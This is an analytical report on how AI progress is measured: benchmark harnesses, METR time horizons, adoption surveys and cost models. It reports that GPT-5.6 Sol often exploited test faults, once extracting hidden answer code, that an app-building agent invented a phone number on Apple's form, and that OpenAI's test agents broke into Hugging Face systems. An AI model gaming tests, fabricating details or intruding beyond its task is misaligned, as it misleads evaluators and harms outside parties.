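Researchers test most AI systems, other than driverless cars, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. To draw a frontier curve, they run many systems on a benchmark, keep the best score at each date and fit a line through those scores.

Evaluators test an AI model together with a harness. The model takes in text or images and produces text. The harness is the software that manages the model's context (the material available to it at any moment), its tools and its attempts during a test. Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. The same model can therefore have many scores on one benchmark, and the evaluator has to choose which to plot.

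| Step | What the evaluator decides | Effect on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which benchmark to use | Sets the scale, and how soon scores reach the top of it |
| 2 | Which models to test, and how many | Testing more models can only raise it |
| 3 | Which reasoning settings to try | Trying several and keeping the best raises it |
| 4 | Which harness to use | A harness that suits the model raises it |
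| 5 | How many attempts to allow, and how much to spend | More of either usually raises it |
| 6 | What counts as success | A lenient rule raises it |
| 7 | Which scores to keep | Keeping only new records means that the curve never falls |
| 8 | Which years to fit | Leaves the scores alone but changes the slope |

Steps 2 to 5 give the evaluator more results to choose from, which raises the maximum just as testing more LEDs from one batch does. But extra effort can also bring out abilities that a careless test would miss, so a higher score is not necessarily misleading.

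### ARC-AGI-3: twelve scores for one model

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score takes into account how many actions the player uses compared with human players. People can solve all of the games.

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, a new model from the American company OpenAI, at six reasoning settings and with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve scores, with the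 cost of each run:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

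The average score is 45% with the Standard harness and 98% with the Provider Adapter. Picking the best reasoning setting adds 18 points to the Standard average but under two points to the Provider Adapter average. The harness therefore mattered far more than the reasoning setting. A curve that plots only the highest score would show 99.9% and omit the other eleven results.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose about eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes the rise look nearly thirteenfold. This is the same kind of error as joining the average installed lamp to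 a laboratory LED. OpenAI had already described the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retain the model's reasoning and compress its conversations, as the Provider Adapter does.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model works with the tools its developer built for it. The lower score is therefore not necessarily the fairer one. A customer who builds a product on OpenAI's software interface can use those tools, so for that customer the 99.9% run may be the more realistic test. That run also cost less than the best Standard run.

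ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels, so readers can see the whole range. ARC Prize also cautions that the games, unlike most real work, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is as generally capable as a person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for the next model to improve, so new benchmarks have to keep replacing old ones that are scored in percentages. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed a measure called the time horizon that can compare models of very different ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. This length indicates the task's difficulty, and the AI usually spends much less time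 on the task.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.
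2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. They recorded over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who takes 30 minutes and another who takes 120 give a length of 60. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length.
3. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task. A program scored every run as a success or a failure.
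4. For each system, they fitted a curve of success rate against task length.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and plotted it against the model's release date.

The fitted curve is a logistic function, the same S-shape that Hetman used for combat aircraft, turned upside down. The predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

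According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing a model for this curve now takes about a thousand runs, and reviewers check suspicious successes by hand. This comes close to event 2d in Novick and Pardee's scheme, an adequate sample of tests, whereas the X-15's top speed came from one flight. METR also chooses the harness for each model after trials on a small separate set of tasks, and it fixes failures that seem to come from the setup. These steps are sensible, but they raise scores above what a hurried user would get.

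METR's human times come from paid workers who were new to each project. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outsiders needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Someone who knows the project may therefore finish a two-hour task in the suite much faster.

When a system succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, even unlimited attempts would solve only about two thirds of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found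 the same clustering across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeated attempts therefore raise the maximum on this benchmark by less than they would if runs were independent.

### From 50% to 80%

Few people would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which follows from the same curve. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). The steeper the curve, the closer the 80% horizon is to the 50% horizon.

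The table shows two models from the American company Anthropic, both on METR's original suite. The bottom three rows follow from the two horizons.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Ratio of the two | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Implied *β* | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Predicted success on an eight-hour task | 11% | 43% |
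| Predicted success on a one-minute task | 98% | 96% |

In nine months the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Over the longer period that Kwa and colleagues studied, the two horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days.

The gap between a system's 50% and 80% horizons can be read as a delay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. If horizons double every seven months, then in 14 months frontier systems should succeed 80% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives about two years.

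Some of this gap comes from the way METR fitted the curve. In the last row of the table, the newer and stronger model has a slightly lower chance of success on a one-minute task, which is hard to believe. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) explained that the logistic curve predicts near-perfect results on very short tasks. When a system fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, by changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. METR had also used a penalty term that made all the curves too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

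METR found that a single slope shared by all the models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and then relaxed another assumption, that difficulty for AI systems rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In their fit, it hardly rises at all between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. Their model predicted held-out data better than the shared-slope version did, and some of its estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

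They did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted an abstract ability score without converting it into human time, the curve was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how fast ability has grown than of the exact length of task a system can handle.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such runs as cheating, and it detected more of them than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

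| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or over two and a half years of progress at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of that confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work.

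METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It thought the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a forecaster could not then use the same model as new evidence for the trend.

Even without cheating, METR's suite was reaching its limits. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That month it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and by mid-August it had added no further model to its chart.

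Earlier, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had also been sensitive to a few tasks. Its horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the model was good at the handful of optimisation tasks among them. Errors in the human completion times also matter more at the top of the range, because the times recorded for the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates. METR thought that correcting for this might reduce the figure by 25 to 40%, but it was very unsure.

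### Fitting the trend

The choice of starting year has a large effect on the slope. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite with a larger one, which has 228 tasks and 31 instead of 14 that take eight hours or more. It then recalculated the doubling time for three periods:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
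| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, about five doublings short of a working month (167 hours). Counting from the model's release in November 2025, the horizon would reach that length in July 2028 at the first rate, September 2027 at the second and February 2027 at the third. All three dates come from the same measurements, and the chart alone cannot show whether the recent acceleration will last.

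Changing the suite also made the line steeper, although the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an earlier model, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and used estimates for the others.

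*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding tools affect the software business, extends METR's trend to horizons of a working day, week, month and year. It follows the rule of leaving out models with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable points but may make the fitted line slightly too flat, because a model near the limit is dropped if it scores high by luck and kept if it scores low. The uncertainty bands come from redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times and do not cover uncertainty about METR's tasks. The study describes its dates as extrapolations and explicitly not as forecasts of when software products will be replaced.

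### An audit of the evidence

A forecaster who doubts METR's curve would want to check it against an independent one. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined whether the public record allows this. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the data could not support his planned analysis.

He assembled 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. Of these, 27 were closed, meaning that their developers keep the models private, and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Many forecasts link a system's METR time horizon to the computing power used to train it, but only seven of the systems had both a horizon and an estimate of training computation. All the open-weight systems had an estimate, but METR's horizons covered only closed systems, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate. Because companies decide what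 to disclose, a forecaster can't treat these gaps as random.

The measurements also came from few sources. Of 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73%) came from METR's programme. By a standard index, the record was as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equally sized sources. METR's results are useful, but they share tasks and scoring methods, so they are not 52 independent confirmations, and any flaw in the tasks affects all of them.

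Costa also compared METR's two suites on seven models that had horizons on both. When the horizon doubled on the old suite, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 1.02 to 1.39, and a slope of 1 would mean that horizons grew at the same rate on both suites. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models. METR's own figure for the new suite since 2019 combines the two scales, because it uses old-suite estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

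He recommends, much as Novick and Pardee did in 1969, that a dated forecast state the exact benchmark version, model, harness, computing budget and scoring rule behind each point, and how the forecaster linked different versions. The audit is a single-author preprint, and its 62 systems are a selection, so the percentages describe his sample and not the whole field. Developers may also have much better unpublished data.

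### The case for tracking the best result

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that the maximum is the right thing to measure for some purposes, even though the harness, the scoring rule and the choice of tasks all seem to be reasons to distrust it. The paper accepts that benchmarks can make AI systems look better than they are, since a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. But benchmarks can also make systems look worse, because a system that could do a job may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA (a test that blocks automated visitors), reaches a usage limit or gets stuck on a badly made web page.

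Estimating average performance requires a large sample, but a few well-funded attempts can show what is possible. One proposal is therefore to give a system one long, realistic task, let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and study the logs closely. Governments and companies need time to prepare, because something that works only under favourable conditions today may soon become widespread.

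Their first test asked a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The system caused the fifth by losing track of login details it had already received. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking on Apple's review cost about $975. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple four weeks before they published, since anyone who repeated this at scale could flood the store with apps.

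In Bright's terms this was a successful field trial (level 3), with the usual limits. Preparation took two dry runs and about eight hours of human work. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The logs also showed that the system had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success shows that a task is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend reporting success rates for a given budget or number of attempts alongside the best case.

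On the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, AI solved two problems on a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The fixed-budget count is the better guide for comparing models or estimating costs, while a mathematician who wants to know whether a problem is within reach of AI would look at all five.

The argument for early warning depends on how the capability might be used. A single capable user is enough to carry out a cyberattack, so the frontier matters for that risk even when hardly anyone has adopted the technology. Predicting that many companies will soon use AI to publish apps because it is now possible assumes that adoption follows quickly, which proved badly wrong for supersonic airliners.

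Frontier curves also have a statistical defence. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any single point on it, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting the error would delay each predicted date by log₂10, or 3.3 doublings, just under two years. They also scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals and changing conditions. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner ones. None of the tasks was as messy as a typical job, so this evidence only partly supports extending the trend to ordinary work.

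The trend's record as a forecast of the frontier is short, but so far it has underestimated progress, whereas Stine overestimated it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of 121 minutes on the new suite. At one doubling every 207 days, the frontier should have reached about five and a half hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured almost 12 hours for that model, and more than seven when it excluded public tasks.

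## What AI does in regular use, and what the frontier curve can forecast

Even a perfect forecast of the frontier would not show how many firms will use AI or what they will gain from it. Both questions concern wide adoption, level 5 in Bright's scheme. The evidence comes from business surveys and the records software developers leave as they work.

### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys part of a sample of 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, including some questions about AI. About 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Federal Reserve note, 2026). The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and reached 22% by the end of July (Tran, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

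The share of firms using AI grew by four percentage points in seven months, or about seven points a year. Canada's two main airlines changed to jets at nearly the same pace in the 1960s, but a firm counts as an AI user after one use in any part of the business, which is a much easier standard to meet than flying jets all day. Over the same seven months, the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth, while the time horizon would have about doubled on the slowest of METR's trends and grown about fivefold on the fastest.

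Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. Under the old question, the share of firms reporting AI use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. Three months later, the share was 18% under the new question. Much of this near-doubling came from the change in wording. Among manufacturers, the new question raised the reported share by 159%.

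Using responses to the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in late 2025 that the employment-weighted share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The new series has since risen, so the fall did not mark the start of a lasting decline.

Other surveys from the same months report very different figures because they count different things. The figures in the table come from Allen and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

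| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Firms that use AI, with large firms counting for more | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| The same | Workers who used it every day of the last week | 12% |
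| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workforce at firms that have adopted any AI | 78% |
| The same | Workforce at firms that use language models | 54% |

None of these figures is wrong. Counts of firms and counts of workers differ because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. Someone can still cite 78% to argue that AI is everywhere, or 12% or 18% to argue the reverse. Of the six, the 12% figure is closest to deployed performance because it takes some account of how much people use the technology.

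Adoption figures also depend on who is surveyed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. Their use of AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Because these owners signed up for a business course, the Census figure is the better guide to small firms in general. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* reports a regional survey in which more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers used AI, up from 40% and 26% in 2025. The survey also found that use within firms was concentrated among a small share of workers.

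Most firms that use AI do little with it. In the Census working paper, 57% of users applied it in three or fewer business functions, 66% used it only to assist people with tasks, and AI had reduced employment in only 2% of firms. Tran reports that in a February survey, about half of the firms using AI did not appear to use it for any specified task. Many firms that don't use AI do not expect to start soon. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most non-adopters say AI does not apply to their operations.

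*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. These answers are opinions, and 654 of the people who answered the productivity question were chief executives or other top officers, who may feel obliged to report progress.

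#### Firms' own forecasts

Forecasters of AI adoption can start from firms' own expectations instead of the frontier, because the Census Bureau also asks firms whether they will be using AI in six months. TechInformed describes a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared the answers with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over 25%, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

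Forecasts of AI's effects have been less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that, a year later, about half that share reported a decline. This year, 39% expect a decline.

Firms expect the Census share of firms using AI to rise by another three percentage points in the six months after July. This forecast seems more reliable than any a reader could derive from a benchmark, but it covers only six months and doesn't cover what the additional firms will do with AI.

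### Code written and software shipped

AI is furthest along in software, a field that leaves detailed records. Developers save their work in batches called commits, propose adding finished changes to the project through pull requests, and package the result for users as releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, helped them identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows the cumulative effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

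| Measure | Level after adoption, with no AI = 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So the same developers wrote 17 times as much code and shipped 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. New apps may be worse than older ones, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. They also mostly cover public projects and leave out software that companies build for their own use.

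Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace any of the other. A single stage with equal weights shows what this implies:

*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the incoming work, *H* is human effort, and the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If both start at 1, raising *X* to 2.8 raises output to 1.24. Unlimited *X* would raise it only to 1.26, because people still have to review and release everything. Their own model has several stages and different weights, but it has the same kind of limit on output.

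#### One company's target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it a favourable case. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

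In the tenth month, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times the earlier level. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which removes company-wide changes in each month. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew over the following months. The event-study estimate reached 1.5 times after three months and 2 times after nine, so a new model would take most of a year to show its full effect even if every developer got it on the day of its release. The gain was also much larger in code projects started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, too small to distinguish from zero).

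The extra work increased the load on reviewers, who each handled twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not have to reverse changes more often than before, which is reassuring, although many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal. Spending on one of the tools rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

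#### Would anyone accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with solutions graded by automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI results by 0.68.

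Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. It also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly, but that result disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

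METR did not conclude that the systems were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, a forecaster who took a benchmark score of 60% to mean "solves 60% of real problems" would have been wrong by about half.

### The success rate at which AI pays

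Whether a firm should hand a task to an AI system depends on costs as well as the success rate. Suppose a person does the task for $400, while running the AI system and having someone check the result costs $70. The checker catches nine in ten failures, and a person then redoes the task for $400. Each failure that goes unnoticed costs $5,000 in lost customers, repairs or penalties.

An average failure then costs 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $860. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost in dollars is

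70 + 860(1 − *p*)

This is below the person's $400 when 1 − *p* is less than 330/860, which means *p* is above about 62%. The AI costs $500 at a 50% success rate and $242 at 80%.

The general condition is *p* > 1 − (*H* − *A*)/(*qS* + (1 − *q*)*H*), where *H* is the cost of the person, *A* the cost of running and checking the AI, *q* the share of failures that go undetected and *S* the cost of each undetected failure. The next table varies one part of the example at a time, with $20 of the $70 assumed to pay for the run and $50 for the check.

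| Change to the example | Expected cost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 + 860(1 − *p*) | 62% |
| The run costs $2 instead of $20 | 52 + 860(1 − *p*) | 60% |
| Checking costs $100 more, but only 1 failure in 100 slips through | 170 + 446(1 − *p*) | 48% |
| A missed failure costs only $400 | 70 + 400(1 − *p*) | 18% |
| A missed failure costs $50,000 | 70 + 5,360(1 − *p*) | 94% |
| A person would do the task for $100 | 70 + 590(1 − *p*) | 95% |

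The harm done by a missed failure matters most. A system that is clearly worth using for a first draft may be useless for a medical dose, even at the same success rate. Better checking helps a great deal even when it more than doubles the cost of each attempt, which suggests that the company He and colleagues studied should have spent some of the money that went to more code on its reviewers instead.

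The success rate in the formula must also count only work that someone would accept. If a system passes the tests on 80% of tasks but maintainers would accept only half of the passing patches, its useful success rate is 40%, and the expected cost is $586. The actual cost would be lower, because a person can often fix a rejected patch for much less than $400.

METR's 50% horizon is a poor guide to what firms will delegate to AI. On the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% success rate corresponds to tasks of almost five hours, 62% to tasks of about two hours, and 94% to tasks of under three minutes, though the last figure depends on the part of the curve that METR trusts least.

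### Where the comparison with speed breaks down

AI developers usually sell the model that set the record, whereas airlines could not buy the X-15. Developers often publish a model's scores on the day it goes on sale. OpenAI took longer than usual with o3, announcing its scores in December 2024 and releasing it in April 2025, but that four-month gap was still far shorter than the 13 to 18 years between a record speed and an airliner that could match it.

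AI models are also much cheaper to copy than aircraft. A second Concorde cost nearly as much to build as the first, whereas another copy of an AI model needs only computing power. Users can replace an old model by changing a setting, so old models stay in use for less time than old aircraft. If performance grows 3.6-fold a year and users change models every six months on average, the fleet calculation used earlier for airlines puts the average model in use less than five months behind the best. If users replaced models at the airlines' rate of 4% a year, the average would be almost three years behind.

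Competitors catch up quickly too. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that the best open models had matched the benchmark scores of closed ones after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at about three months. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model at cost and adapt it, and its original developer can't withdraw it.

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models that scored about as well on a general-knowledge benchmark as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In November 2022 such a model cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). By October 2024 one cost $0.07, an average nineteenfold fall each year. Epoch found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the capability.

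Falling prices alone can make the adoption condition easier to meet. In the example, if a run costs $300 when a model is new and the check costs $50, the required success rate is 94%. If the price of a run falls tenfold, to $30, the required rate drops to 63% with no improvement in the model. Further price cuts make little difference, because checking and failures then account for most of the cost. Supersonic flight never had a comparable initial fall in price.

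Cheaper tokens have not led to smaller bills, however. Spending at He and colleagues' company rose because developers used far more tokens, and about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI. People also tend to want the newest models, which cost more than older ones.

In Bright's terms, AI moves from a laboratory result to first commercial use in weeks or months, where aircraft took years. The slow stage is from first sale to wide adoption, and the frontier curve contains no information about it. A forecaster can use the curve to predict what customers will soon be able to buy, which was often impossible with the speed record. Predicting what customers will do with those products requires knowing the costs of checking and failure, how long people need to learn, and how quickly firms reorganize their work.

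### Models that developers hold back

The lag before release is short only if the developer is willing to release the system. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because of concerns about misuse, and published it that November. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent part of the next seven months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. Developers now have stronger reasons to wait, and the newest systems can pose risks before anyone outside the company uses them.

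In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company responded by shutting down its model-training service, restoring it with more restrictions, and pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

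These measures affected Astra more than they affected research. In the week after 7 August, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. When OpenAI began to release Astra in September, the public version refused advanced requests about hacking, according to the company's launch announcement. The gap between demonstrated and deployed performance in hacking was therefore OpenAI's own choice. The American ban on supersonic flight over land also kept a working technology out of use, but a regulator imposed that ban and the manufacturers opposed it.

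If a developer keeps its best model inside the company, a chart of released models understates the frontier, and a chart that includes internal tests overstates what customers can use. The lag before release may also lengthen as models improve, since more capable models raise more concerns for their developers. A lag measured in 2024, when few models raised such concerns, could therefore be too short for 2027. An open model with the same ability would give everyone access to it despite the restriction, so the lag depends heavily on whether open models remain a few months behind in the riskiest abilities.

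### Risks that need only one system

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a curve of average use would have given no warning of the break-in. For risks of this kind, the frontier curve is the right one to watch.

A low success rate offers little protection against attackers either. In the cost example, a system that succeeds 5% of the time would be worthless to a firm, but an attacker who can try it against 50 independent targets has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of at least one success. The attacker pays for the runs but does not bear the cost of most failures. Outcomes are often correlated, as Nguyen and Fithian found for repeated runs on the same task, so 50 attempts on one well-defended target would give much worse odds than one attempt on each of 50 different targets.

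A frontier curve gives the earliest date at which a dangerous ability could exist, but it doesn't forecast how much harm will occur. How often people misuse the ability depends on who has access, what else they need (laboratory skill, money, a way to escape arrest) and whether defenders get the same tools. The distinction between a record and regular use therefore applies to attackers as well as customers.

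### Slow diffusion or fast laboratories

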